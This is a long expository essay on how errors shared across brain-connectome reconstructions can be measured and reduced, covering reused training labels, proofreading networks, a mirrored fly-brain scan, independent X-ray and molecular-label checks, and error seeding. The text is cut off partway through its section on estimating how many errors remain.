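To train a reconstruction program, experts take a small block of images and mark every neuron and synapse in it by hand. The work is slow, so laboratories reuse each other's blocks. Much research on fly tissue goes back to CREMI, a competition that opened in 2016 with three pairs of cubes, each 5 micrometres wide. Entrants trained their programs on one cube of each pair, and the organisers scored the programs on the other. The cubes come from the same images of a female fly's brain that FlyWire later used.

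Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues (2021) report in *Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset* that all three training cubes come from the calyx, the part of the mushroom bodies that takes in signals about smell. By their count the cubes contain 1,965 synapses, although the organisers called the data large and diverse. Buhmann and colleagues trained their own synapse detector on these cubes and then ran it on about 32 million cubic micrometres of brain, some 85,000 times the labelled volume.

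FlyWire depends on the CREMI labels for both its segmentation and its synapses. The training data for its segmentation (Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues, 2021, *FlyWire*) include the CREMI cubes, a fresh annotation of one of them, and extra volumes of structures that CREMI covers thinly. FlyWire originally took its synapses from Buhmann's detector and refined them with a program that finds the narrow cleft between the two cells at a synapse. That program was also trained on CREMI (Heinrich, Funke and colleagues, 2018, *Synaptic Cleft Segmentation in Non-Isotropic Volume Electron Microscopy*). Google's separate segmentation of the same brain (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019, *Automated Reconstruction of a Serial-Section EM Drosophila Brain with Flood-Filling Networks*) used networks trained mainly on the CREMI region, so comparing it with FlyWire's would mean comparing two segmentations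 trained on many of the same examples.

Laboratories can also reuse a trained network instead of the labels. The CREMI organisers put one online in 2017. Training for BANC's synapse detector also began with FlyWire's images. Bates and colleagues tuned only one of its two networks with labels from their own fly, 721 in all.

Builders who use their own labels may still end up with similar designs if they choose them by the same benchmark. *An Out-of-Domain Synapse Detection Challenge for Microwasp Brain Connectomes* (2023) points out that CREMI's test cubes lie close to its training cubes, so a good score is weak evidence about the rest of the brain. The microwasp challenge takes its own test volumes from several brains. The problem extends beyond CREMI. *Towards Generalized Synapse Detection Across Invertebrate Species* (2025) reports that researchers develop and validate most synapse detectors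 within a single dataset.

| Labelled data | Tissue | Size | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMI | one female fly | six cubes, 5 micrometres wide | FlyWire, Google, many method papers |
| SNEMI3D (2013) | mouse cortex | training block of about 6 × 6 × 3 micrometres | scoring of segmentation methods |
| Microwasp challenge | three wasp brains | 14 volumes | scoring of synapse detectors |
| Male fly test cubes | one male fly | 114 cubes, 2.4 micrometres wide | checking the male map's synapses |

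Method papers often combine these resources. *Self-Supervised Neuron Segmentation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) pre-trains a network on FlyWire's images, then tests it on CREMI and on mouse blocks from SNEMI3D. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) trains several networks on all three CREMI training cubes and pools their predictions. Pooling reduces chance variation between networks, but it cannot make up for a kind of synapse missing from the cubes.

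### When the labels leave something out

Researchers usually grade a synapse detector by its F-score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reported synapses that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real synapses that it reports):

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Buhmann's detector scored 0.73 in the calyx, 0.68 in the lateral horn, 0.66 in the ellipsoid body and 0.59 in the protocerebral bridge. Buhmann and colleagues noticed that the score fell with distance from the training cubes and concluded that the detector needed more varied examples. The detector also had trouble with synapses between two axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

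Yu and colleagues (2025), in *New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, set out to improve on the old detector, which struggled with cells that have dark interiors, synapses between axons, and complicated synapses that involve many cells. They attributed these weaknesses to limited ground truth and to the difficulty of the synapses themselves. They built up new labels over repeated rounds, trained new networks on them, and searched the whole brain again.

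The F-score rose by as much as 0.23 in the difficult places, which included light-sensing cells in the eye and touch and hearing cells in the antenna. For a detector with equal precision and recall, this would mean finding 23 more of every 100 real synapses. The score stayed about the same in parts of the calyx and lateral horn, where Buhmann and colleagues had tested their detector. A laboratory that tested both detectors only there would have judged them equally good. According to FlyWire's *What's New?*, the switch to updated synapses came in the third quarter of 2025, so the 2024 fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues relied on the old ones.

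Another detector trained on CREMI would probably have missed many of the same synapses. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,965 labelled synapses involve dark cells. A network that misses all ten loses half a percentage point of recall, so training gives it little reason to learn them, whatever its design. Test cubes from the same region will contain few such synapses too, so the loss barely affects the benchmark. (Some designs may still cope better than others with unfamiliar cells.)

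Heinrich's program gives a limited hint of how much a different network adds. When Buhmann and colleagues used it to filter their results, the F-score rose by only 0.01 or 0.02 in each of the four regions. However, a filter can only remove false synapses, so this comparison cannot show whether Heinrich's program would have found real ones that Buhmann's missed.

Detectors trained on separate labels can still have the same weaknesses. When Berg and colleagues tested the male map's detector, it missed many synapses in the lamina, the outermost part of the visual system. Some synapses there look unusual, and the training examples had included too few of them. The male map came from a different fly, laboratory and microscope, but its detector also had trouble near the eye, where many light-sensing cells end. They found the problem because they had spread their test cubes across 81 regions. They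 then trained another detector on the lamina cubes and drew new cubes to test it.

Gaps of this kind do more damage than the same number of scattered misses. In an early account of FlyWire, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2020) estimated that proofreading would attach 44.6 percent of synapses to neurons on both sides. They argued that most connections would survive, because many pairs of neurons share several synapses. If a map captures each synapse independently with probability $p$, it captures at least one of $n$ with probability

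$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a detector finds each synapse independently with probability $p = 0.446$, it finds at least one synapse in 83 percent of three-synapse connections and 99.7 percent of ten-synapse connections, matching the figures from Dorkenwald and colleagues. But if it finds only 5 percent of the synapses made by a dark cell, it misses a ten-synapse connection from that cell 60 percent of the time. Two builders whose detectors share this weakness would often agree that the neurons are unconnected.

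### Proofreading that learns from proofreading

Automatic proofreading can carry errors from one map to another. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 40,000 decisions people made about whether to join two neighbouring fragments while proofreading the male fly. Its inputs were the images around the contact and the outline of each fragment. On 20,000 other decisions, it reached more than 90 percent precision at 90 percent recall. Since only a fifth of the candidate pairs belonged together, people could recover 90 percent of the correct joins by checking the fifth that the network ranked highest.

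Huang and colleagues also ran the network on about a million small fragments that nobody had examined, and accepted 200,000 joins without a person checking each one. This saved about four person-years of work and added 1.3 percentage points to the share of synaptic links with both cells identified. They chose a threshold with an estimated error rate below 3 percent, which would allow up to 6,000 false joins. Berg and colleagues note that each fragment has few synapses, so any one mistake does little harm.

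Systematic proofreading errors threaten redundancy more than random ones because a network can learn them. Training largely averages out occasional misclicks, but if proofreaders regularly join fibres across a certain kind of dark smear, the network can learn to do the same wherever the smear appears. The candidate pairs also leave a gap in the training data, because proofreaders mostly saw pairs that the original segmentation program had classified with low confidence and seldom judged those it had kept apart with high confidence.

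The error estimate also depends on human judgement. One proofreader reviewed 2,000 proposed joins and passed those that seemed clearly correct. A colleague then examined only the rest, so could not catch any false joins that the first proofreader had passed. Their judgements varied on the joins that both examined.

Huang and colleagues plan to test whether decisions from existing maps can guide the proofreading of new ones. That would save a great deal of labour. But if two builders of a human emulation both used a proofreader trained on one laboratory's decisions, they could make the same mistakes in some places where they would otherwise have disagreed, and comparing their reconstructions would not reveal those mistakes.

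### One general-purpose model behind several builders

Some newer systems start from a model that can already outline objects in ordinary pictures and video. In *Probe-EM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned one such model, Meta's SAM 2, on an existing collection of neuron images. They used it to trace cells in a mouse's suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's clock, without training on any labels from that tissue. Starting from cell bodies, it reached an F-score of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for the best of three programs trained on the tissue. Its precision was 0.57, so about 43% of what it added was wrong.

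A model like this could make two builders more diverse if one used it and the other had learned only from CREMI, but it would make them less diverse if both used it. Jiang and colleagues also gave the model's suggestions to three human annotators, who then worked a third faster and somewhat more accurately. Annotators at two laboratories who rely on the same suggestions may start to make the same mistakes.

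Running one model repeatedly adds some redundancy, but less than separate builders might. For some joins, Probe-EM makes five attempts from different starting points and can require four to succeed. Li and colleagues ran Google's segmentation five times and kept a join only if every run had made it. Merge errors became very rare, and in the finished segmentation 516 of 525 test neurons had less than 1 percent of their length in merged pieces. Split errors became more common, because a split in any run was kept in the final result. This method removes false joins that depend on where a run starts, but not those the network makes from every starting point.

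### Leaving out the same biology

Two builders with perfect and entirely separate image readers could still produce the same wrong emulation. The FlyWire diagram, which *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presents, records chemical synapses but not gap junctions (direct electrical links). Suppose that neuron B has ten neighbours joined to it by gap junctions, each a tenth as conductive as B's own leak. If all ten neighbours sit at a voltage $V$ above rest, B settles at

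$$V_B = \frac{10 \times 0.1}{1 + 10 \times 0.1}\,V = \frac{V}{2}$$

When $V$ is 11 millivolts, B's voltage rises by 5.5 millivolts, which may be enough to make it fire. Every emulation without gap junctions predicts no rise, so adding more of them makes their agreement look more impressive without correcting the error.

Models also tend to leave out neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers still don't know how much gap junctions, neuromodulators or glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) matter for a faithful emulation. The fact that builders commonly leave them out is not evidence that doing so is harmless, though it may be for some circuits.

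Builders also make a less obvious assumption about each neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases, which helps determine whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Bates and colleagues and Berg and colleagues both trained networks to predict the transmitter from the images, using cell types whose transmitter earlier experiments had identified. A mistake in that literature could cause errors in both maps. Berg and colleagues also excluded from their training data cell types known to release more than one transmitter, and their method assigns each neuron a single transmitter. Huang and colleagues suggest that transmitter predictions could one day help decide which fragments belong to the same neuron, on the assumption that each neuron has one transmitter type. The reconstructed wiring would then depend on that assumption too.

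Builders can test such choices by varying them. One builder might add gap junctions at several plausible strengths while another leaves them out. If the emulations behave differently, the choice matters and someone needs to measure the junctions. Similar behaviour offers some reassurance, but only for the strengths and behaviours tested.

### Measuring the overlap

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often two separately trained reconstruction systems make the same error in the same brain tissue. Yu and colleagues compared each synapse detector separately with expert labels, which doesn't show how many errors the two share. Yad and Nabila, in their study of the fly's compass, measured how much the two detectors' maps differ, but a synapse that both miss does not show up as a difference.

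The experiment would be fairly simple. A laboratory would choose blocks throughout the brain that neither builder had trained on, have experts label them, and record which true synapses each builder missed. If builders A and B miss shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, and both miss a share $p_{AB}$, the correlation between their misses is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

The male fly's 114 test cubes, which contain 16,870 labelled receiving sites, suggest that a test set of this size is practical. The male map's recall was 0.81. Two detectors with that recall would both miss about 610 of the sites if their errors were independent. If they missed the same 1,600, the correlation between their misses would be 0.38. Plotting the shared misses by region, cell type and fibre thickness would show where agreement deserves less trust. The laboratory should do the same for false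 synapses and bad joins, since two builders can also invent the same connection.

Getting good labels is the difficult part. In three small cubes, Buhmann and colleagues found that people agreed with one another at F-scores of 0.79, 0.83 and 0.73, while their detector agreed with the human labels at 0.70, 0.73 and 0.73. A count of errors based on one person's labels would therefore mix the builders' shared errors with that person's own.

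Bates and colleagues checked BANC more carefully. Experts labelled 16 blocks without seeing the detector's output, and two people checked every link. The experts then reviewed the detector's correct results, false alarms and misses, and corrected any mistakes. Even this procedure cannot reveal a synapse that the experts and the detector all overlooked. Finding such synapses, or faults in the images themselves, would take another kind of measurement.

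### Making builders less alike

Making new labels is practical, at least for small brains. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) reuses the design of Buhmann's detector but trains it on nine newly labelled cubes of bee brain. Its F-scores, from 0.64 to 0.75, are close to those in the fly. Retraining on new labels removes any gap peculiar to the CREMI labels. However, the design reports only one sender for each receiving site, so it will miss some synapses where several cells send signals to one site, whatever labels it is trained on.

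The people who make the labels should differ too, and this needs checking. Aelysia, a company in Bristol, did much of the proofreading for BANC, and some of its staff co-authored the male map. Shared staff bring experience, but also shared habits in deciding where a faint fibre ends or what counts as a synapse.

Builders should receive the original images as well as any repaired version. Where several slices in a row were missing, Li and colleagues used a neural network to generate replacements, which allowed tracing to continue through about 60 percent of the affected fibres. Builders that received only the repaired version might all follow the same invented path.

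Different detection strategies may help more than different training runs. Berg and colleagues look for the T-shaped structure on the sending side of a fly synapse, whereas BANC's detector starts from the receiving side, so the two should have trouble with different synapses. Running both on one scan, each with its own labels and annotators, would be a good first test of whether builders can miss different synapses. Both could still miss a synapse that is faint on both sides.

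## One destructive scan and the other measurements that can check it

Builders trained on different labels would still work from the same images, so a fault in those images would affect them all. To find such a fault, someone has to re-examine the tissue or compare the scan with another measurement of the same brain. Whether either is possible depends largely on what the laboratory did before it cut the brain.

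### What remains after imaging

*Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues, 2025) explains that electrons penetrate at most a few hundred nanometres into tissue, so imaging a brain in depth with an electron microscope requires removing or separating its layers. Some methods consume the tissue, leaving nothing to image again. Ion-beam milling, which Janelia used for the hemibrain and the male fly, destroys each layer to expose the next. In block-face imaging, a blade inside the microscope shaves the top off the block, and the microscope photographs the fresh surface.

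A laboratory can instead cut the block into slices, collect them on tape or small metal grids, and store them after imaging. The FlyWire slices were collected this way, as were the worm slices that researchers imaged again years after White's group had finished with them. If an image is blurred, missing or out of order, the laboratory can retake it. However, the resolution in depth is coarser, because a slice is several times thicker than the layer an ion beam removes.

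Some information cannot be recovered from stored slices. A slice that fell apart during cutting is gone, and where a slice folded, one layer of tissue covers another. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of the cubic millimetre reconstruction of mouse cortex had to divide the volume and reconstruct the parts separately because slices were lost.

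Even a narrow gap can make a fibre hard to trace. Suppose three slices, each 40 nanometres thick, are missing, and a fibre crosses the 120-nanometre gap at 60 degrees from the vertical. It comes out $120 \times \tan 60^\circ \approx 208$ nanometres to one side. If the fibres there are 100 nanometres thick, it has moved by about two fibre widths, and a different fibre may lie directly below the point where it entered. A builder can extrapolate from the fibre's direction, but the estimate may be wrong if the fibre bends within the gap.

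Poor preparation also leaves permanent flaws in the tissue. In FlyWire's fly, Schlegel and colleagues found that the axons of one type of smell neuron are nearly black inside on the left of the brain and normal on the right. The difference suggests a fault in the preparation, and the darkening made synapses harder to detect. New images of the same slices would show the same dark axons, and they still wouldn't show most of the receptors and ion channels.

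Information theory gives this limit an exact form. Let $T$ be the true wiring of the tissue, $S$ the scan, and $B_1, \dots, B_n$ the maps that $n$ builders make from it. If the builders have no other access to this particular brain, then

$$I(T; B_1, \dots, B_n) \le I(T; S)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. All the maps together cannot contain more information about the brain than the scan does. (Builders may also know how brains are usually wired, but that is part of what anyone knows about $T$ before seeing the scan.) Suppose that two fibres enter a gap and two leave it, and that the scan fits a straight path and a crossed one equally well. Each builder then has an even chance of being right, and so does a vote of a thousand builders. A second measurement of the same tissue, $M$, can raise the limit, because $I(T; S, M)$ may be larger than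 $I(T; S)$.

### A fly brain in mirror image

FlyWire is based on a scan called FAFB, for "full adult fly brain", which Yeager's *Entire Fruit Fly Brain Imaged with Electron Microscopy* describes as 21 million images. The left-right axis was inverted during acquisition, so the images showed the brain mirrored, and the fault went unnoticed for years. CREMI was using pieces of the scan by 2016, and laboratories aligned, segmented, proofread and annotated the mirrored images.

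Such a mistake is hard to spot in a fly's brain because the two halves are so alike. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) calls the asymmetric body, a pair of small structures near the middle, the only clearly asymmetrical structure in the fly brain. In *Neuroarchitecture of the Drosophila central complex*, Wolff and Rubin (2018) had examined the pair in more than 167 brains with light microscopes and described the right one as larger. Schlegel and colleagues put the usual difference at about fourfold, but in FlyWire the larger one appeared on the left.

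The discrepancy could have been a peculiarity of this fly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, the 2023 preprint of the study by Schlegel and colleagues, reports that several other researchers had also noticed it, and that the team first considered whether the fly's left and right sides were reversed. Such flies seem to be extremely rare. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* (2023) reports that neurons feeding this structure supply mainly the right side in about 95 percent of normal flies and both sides in the other 5 percent. Neither pattern matches what FlyWire showed. But any single fly could be an exception, so comparing it with more flies could make an error look likely without proving it.

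Schlegel and colleagues used the stored slices to confirm that the inversion had happened during imaging. They chose grids with conspicuous flaws in the staining or preparation, photographed them with a light microscope, and compared the photographs with low-magnification electron images of the same slices. An irregular flaw looks different when mirrored, so the comparison showed whether the electron images were flipped. If an ion beam had consumed the brain, no slices would have been left to check.

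Comparing different builders' reconstructions could not have revealed the fault. A reflection changes the position $(x, y, z)$ to $(-x, y, z)$ but preserves every distance and every contact between fibres, so the table of synapses stays the same. Google's segmentation of this brain and FlyWire's could therefore have agreed perfectly while both were reversed. Expert labels drawn on the same images would have been reversed too, and emulations built from the two maps would have responded identically to every test.

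If a laboratory scanned a person's brain in mirror image, the emulation would go wrong where it connects to the outside world. The builders would connect the left half of a camera's view to the neurons they believed served the left half of the visual field, but those neurons would really serve the right half. Ordinary writing would then look like mirror writing to the emulation, whichever builder had made it.

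By the time the inversion was discovered, so much work relied on the mirrored images that Schlegel and colleagues considered it impractical to correct them. They kept the images reversed and corrected only the left and right labels. To overlay FlyWire's neurons on the hemibrain's, you still have to flip one set first, and fafbseg-py's *Mirroring FlyWire neurons* gives the code. An asymmetric mark made on the block before cutting could have revealed the inversion in the first images.

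### X-ray images of the uncut block

X-rays can pass through millimetres of tissue, so a laboratory can image a whole block before cutting it. Coarse images take little time. *Quantifying Mesoscale Neuroanatomy Using X-Ray Microtomography* (2017) describes scanning a millimetre-scale piece of cortex in about six minutes, with pixels 0.65 micrometres wide. This is much too coarse for thin fibres, but an overview that shows blood vessels and cell bodies would be enough to catch a mirrored stack, slices in the wrong order, or a missing piece.

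Finer images need far more radiation, because the dose rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution:

$$\text{dose} \propto \frac{1}{(\text{smallest visible detail})^4}$$

Halving the smallest visible detail takes 16 times the dose, which can soften the resin around the tissue and eventually destroy the sample. Bosch and colleagues cooled their samples to below −178 °C, corrected for changes in shape by computer, and used a resin that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft. They reached a resolution of 38 nanometres in a block of about 10 × 10 × 5 micrometres. Getting from there to 20 nanometres would take about 13 times the dose. (Earlier work had reached about 100 nanometres in a cube 100 micrometres wide.)

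They then milled some of the samples with an ion beam and took electron images of the same tissue to check the X-ray images against them. In a sample about 20 micrometres across, annotators who used only the X-ray images found 225 of the 338 synapses visible in the electron images of five dendrites. In another test, annotators used the X-ray images to judge whether random cubes one micrometre wide contained a synapse. They recognised 65 percent of the cubes that did, and 80 percent of their positive answers were correct. Results seemed better in the smaller, higher-resolution sample, but the test there covered only 29 cubes.

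An X-ray image that misses a third of the synapses is a poor check on a list of synapses, because a listed synapse could be real even if the image doesn't show it. The image is more useful for checking the routes of fibres. When a slice is missing from the electron images, the X-ray image still contains that stretch and may show whether two fibres ran straight or crossed. It could also reveal a cell body attached to the wrong branches, an error that occurred in FlyWire. For now, these uses are limited to fairly thick fibres. When Bosch and colleagues ran ordinary segmentation software on the X-ray images, many fibres matched the electron images, but some of the thinner ones were split or merged.

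Unlike milling, X-ray imaging can be repeated on the same sample by someone else. In *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue*, Pacureanu, Thies and colleagues (2025) imaged one stained sample at two synchrotrons (large machines that produce intense X-rays), using a different technique at each. Two laboratories could therefore check each other's images as well as their maps.

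X-rays can also link a map to the living tissue. For *Anatomy and activity patterns in a multifunctional motor neuron*, researchers recorded the activity of a ganglion, a small cluster of neurons, with a dye that responds to voltage. They then preserved the ganglion, took X-ray images of it, and found the same cell bodies in both. Matching the cells this way would reveal a recorded response that had been assigned to the wrong cell. The researchers also traced fibres inward from the cell bodies in the X-ray images, so they could limit the electron microscopy largely to the central tangle of fibres. This saved effort, but because the X-ray images had helped build the map, they could no longer serve as a fully independent check on it.

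### Labelled cells as an answer key

Some neurons can be made to produce a fluorescent protein that fills the cell. Their branches then show up under a light microscope and can be traced without anyone having to judge where the membrane runs.

Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used such cells to test LICONN, a way of mapping tissue with a light microscope. They embed the tissue in gels that swell in water, which enlarges it about 16-fold in every direction. An ordinary light microscope can separate points about 280 nanometres apart. In the enlarged tissue, it can separate points that were originally about 20 nanometres apart, or about 50 in depth. One dye marks protein in general, which shows all the cells, and antibodies mark chosen molecules in other colours. The largest volume was about a thousandth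 of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and took 6.5 hours to image.

For the test, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which a few neurons make green fluorescent protein. Two tracers independently followed 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in all, using images without the green signal and with only a starting point marked in each labelled axon. They then compared results and agreed on an answer wherever they differed. Compared with the green signal, one of the 37 agreed paths was wrong, a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre. In a similar test on dendrites, the tracers found 259 of 289 spines, or 90 percent.

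These figures measure the errors that remain after two builders have worked separately and settled their differences. The missed spines are the more worrying result, because most excitatory synapses in the cortex are on spines. The axon figure is very uncertain because it is based on only one error, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about six per millimetre.

More labelled fibre would allow a tighter estimate of the error rate. The Heidelberg group counted one tracing decision for every 0.7 micrometres of fibre, so 880 micrometres contain about 1,260 decisions. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 46,000 correct decisions, or about 32 millimetres of labelled fibre traced without a mistake. The fibre would have to come from many cells and regions, because decisions along one fibre are not a random sample. A label that only some types of neuron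 carry would also leave the other types untested.

Using the same test on an electron-microscope map takes an extra step because, as Tavakoli and colleagues point out, preparing tissue for electron microscopy is not directly compatible with showing specific molecules. The laboratory would have to photograph the labelled cells first and then find them in the electron images by their shape and position. LICONN is hard to combine with an electron-microscope scan of the same piece, because it uses heat and chemicals to break down the tissue's structure so that the gel can swell. A laboratory could instead cut a brain into slabs, expand some and scan the neighbouring ones with an electron microscope. Builders could then compare the density of synapses on either side of the boundary between two slabs, and perhaps the fibres that cross it, but they could not check individual synapses.

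### Barcodes that identify a cell at a distance

With a single colour, researchers can trace a labelled cell but cannot tell apart two labelled cells that touch. Park and colleagues, at the research organisation E11 Bio and elsewhere, developed PRISM, which gives neurons many different labels. They injected a mixture of viruses into a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Each virus carried the gene for one of 18 marker proteins, and each cell took up a random selection of the viruses. After the mouse's death, they expanded the tissue fivefold and stained for a few proteins at a time, washing out the antibodies between rounds. The images cover about 10 million cubic micrometres, with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of about 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres.

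Eighteen proteins that are each present or absent allow $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations, or barcodes. Of the 298 cell bodies in the images, 146 had at least one marker, and 120 of those had a unique barcode. By the published counts, only 20 of the 10,585 possible pairs of labelled cells shared a barcode, about 1 in 530. If a builder fused two labelled neurons by mistake, their barcodes would therefore almost always differ, although the proteins are harder to read in a thin fibre than in a cell body.

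The brightness of each protein at the cell body closely matched its brightness at the far end of the cell ($R^2 = 0.82$), so fibres that can't be followed across a gap can still be matched by their barcodes on either side. Simulated gaps suggested that this might work over hundreds of micrometres, far more than the thickness of a few lost slices.

With barcodes, the expected distance that automatic tracing covered before an error was eight times as long as with a single colour. When software used the barcodes to rejoin broken fragments, a standard measure of split errors fell from 0.144 to 0.057, but the matching measure of merge errors rose from 0.010 to 0.029. Neighbouring cells sometimes have similar barcodes, and the software can then join them wrongly.

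If builders use all 18 proteins to make the map, the barcodes are no longer an independent check. A laboratory could keep a few of them secret. Each marker appeared on average in 22 percent of the labelled cells, so if markers occur independently, the chance that two random cells match on all of $k$ withheld markers is

$$(0.22^2 + 0.78^2)^k \approx 0.66^k$$

With four markers withheld, this is 19 percent, so the check could expose about 81 percent of false joins between labelled cells. (The formula is somewhat optimistic. For all 18 markers it predicts one match in about 1,900 pairs instead of the observed 1 in 530, and most of the repeated barcodes belonged to cells with only one marker.)

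This kind of check can reduce errors that all the builders share, which adding more builders cannot do. In the earlier example of a failed stain, every builder wrongly joined two fibres at 0.1 percent of places. If 49 percent of the tissue's cells also carried barcodes, only 26 percent of the false joins would involve two unlabelled cells. If the barcodes exposed all the other false joins, the shared error rate would fall to 0.026 percent.

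Extending this to a human brain would be difficult. With 86 billion neurons and 262,144 barcodes, each barcode would belong to about 328,000 neurons even if they were spread evenly. A barcode only has to distinguish a cell from those a builder might confuse it with, so this sharing is less of a problem than it seems. Park and colleagues estimate from simulations that in a group of 5,000 cells, about half would have unique barcodes. The greater obstacle is that living cells have to make the proteins, so viruses would have to be delivered throughout a person's brain before death.

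### Whether a synapse excites or inhibits

Two maps can agree on every connection and still have the wrong sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for some connections. In mammals, builders commonly infer the sign from where an axon's synapses are. They count an axon as excitatory if it mostly contacts spines and as inhibitory if it mostly contacts dendritic shafts.

Tavakoli and colleagues stained mouse cortex for SHANK2, a protein found at excitatory synapses, and gephyrin, found at inhibitory ones, and examined 351 labelled synapses on 11 dendrites. About 96 percent of spine heads had only the excitatory protein, and 93.5 percent of the synapses on shafts had the inhibitory one, so position is a good guide to whether a synapse in this tissue is excitatory or inhibitory. But a builder that treated every shaft synapse as inhibitory would give 6.5 percent of them the wrong sign, and another builder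 using the same rule would make the same mistakes. The 6.5 percent is a rough figure because it comes from only about 28 shaft synapses in one mouse.

Neural networks can predict a fly neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. A laboratory can test these predictions by staining other flies for proteins associated with a particular transmitter, or by measuring which genes the cells express. The test is informative only for cell types left out of the training data. It also checks cell types rather than individual neurons, so it would miss a neuron that differs from the rest of its type.

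For a human emulation, the laboratory would have to stain the original brain, since its neurons have no known counterparts in other people. LICONN shows that this is feasible in small pieces of tissue, which Tavakoli and colleagues stained for the proteins that load glutamate and GABA, the main excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, into the sending side of a synapse. They also warn that expansion damages some of the targets that antibodies recognise, so a missing stain does not prove that the molecule was absent.

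Molecular staining could also make builders less alike. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network to detect excitatory synapses using antibody markers as labels instead of human annotations. Trained on about 13,650 synapses, it reached an F-score of 0.92 on a small test volume. A detector trained this way would not pick up annotators' habits, but it could reproduce gaps in the antibody staining.

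### How independent the checks are

Each of these measurements shares some steps with the scan, so it cannot reveal faults that arose in those steps. The table covers the case in which stored slices are scanned with an electron microscope and the other measurements come from the same tissue.

| Fault | Second builder | New images of stored slices | X-rays before cutting | Labelled or barcoded cells |
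|---|---|---|---|---|
| One builder misreads a clear image | yes | yes | for thick fibres | in labelled cells |
| Images mirrored or out of order | no | yes | yes | yes, if recorded separately |
| Slice lost in cutting | at most as a disagreement | no | for thick fibres | in labelled cells |
| Heavy-metal stain missing | at most as a disagreement | no | no | in labelled cells |
| Tissue damaged during preservation | no | no | no | only if recorded in life |

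The X-ray images that Bosch and colleagues took depend on the same heavy metals as the electron images. A membrane that the metals missed would probably be faint in both, so agreement between the two is weak evidence there. Fluorescent proteins don't depend on the metals, so they are a better check for such membranes.

Using similar software can also make two maps less independent. Tavakoli and colleagues segmented their light-microscope images with flood-filling networks, which Google also uses for electron-microscope images. If a laboratory imaged two neighbouring slabs with different kinds of microscopy but segmented both with similar networks, the two maps could still tend to miss very thin fibres.

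Preservation is the hardest step to check because it comes before nearly all the measurements. Chemical fixation changes the spaces between cells, as Tavakoli and colleagues note. If a branch swells or breaks during preservation, X-rays, electrons and antibodies will all show the damaged branch. Only measurements from the living brain come earlier, and recordings like those from the ganglion show what a cell did rather than how all its synapses were arranged. X-ray techniques like the one Bosch and colleagues used also work on frozen tissue, so comparing frozen and chemically fixed pieces could show what fixation usually changes, but not what it changed at a particular synapse.

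### What to plan before cutting

Checks that depend on living cells have to begin before death. Fluorescent proteins and barcodes require genes that the cells carry while alive, and activity recordings require a working brain. A person would have to consent to a medical procedure done mainly to check a later emulation. If nobody does this while the person is alive, later checks can use only what the preserved tissue still contains.

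Next, at preservation, the laboratory has to set aside any tissue that it wants to expand or stain for molecules, because metal staining and resin make both much harder. No other brain can supply a copy of that tissue, so the laboratory will have no ordinary electron-microscope map of it. The laboratory also has to choose a resin, and two of the checks may conflict. Bosch and colleagues found that their tough resin withstood X-rays and ion-beam milling well, but they say that cutting it into very thin slices may need further work. A laboratory that wants both fine X-ray images and slices it can store should first test the whole procedure on other tissue.

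Before cutting, the laboratory should mark the block so that left, right, top and bottom are unmistakable, and take at least a coarse X-ray image. It then has to decide whether to store slices or consume the tissue. Before any builder starts, it should also decide which measurements the builders may use and which it will withhold for checking. A builder that has seen the X-ray images or all the barcodes can fit its map to them, and a match would then be much weaker evidence that the map is correct.

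## Planted errors and synthetic brains with known answers

Barcodes and X-ray images can reveal errors that builders made by accident. A laboratory can also plant errors in a map and count how many its proofreaders find. Because it knows where every planted error is, it can see which ones everybody missed, which comparing two maps cannot show.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Sundell, Torkar and colleagues point out that a company can follow a software safety standard step by step and still have no estimate of how many faults remain. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way to estimate this number, called error seeding. *Software Quality*, an article for programmers, describes a process in which one team member plants a known number of faults in a program and the others try to find as many faults as they can. The share of planted faults they find estimates the share of real faults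 they have found.

Suppose a laboratory plants 200 errors in a brain map. Its proofreaders find 150 of them, or 75 percent, along with 600 real errors. If those 600 are also 75 percent of the total, the number of real errors was

$$N = 600 \times \frac{200}{150} = 800$$

and 200 remain. With only 200 planted errors, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 730 to 875. If the proofreaders had found all 200, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 1.5 percent of such errors.

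The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If proofreaders find 75 percent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the 600 real errors they found are out of 1,200, and 600 remain instead of the estimated 200.

Capture-recapture, the fish-counting method, needs no planted errors, only two reviewers who search separately. (A 1977 report from the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center (1977) covers both methods, under the names "seeding" and "tagging".) If the first reviewer finds 300 errors and the second finds 280, with 210 on both lists, the estimated total is

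$$N = \frac{300 \times 280}{210} = 400$$

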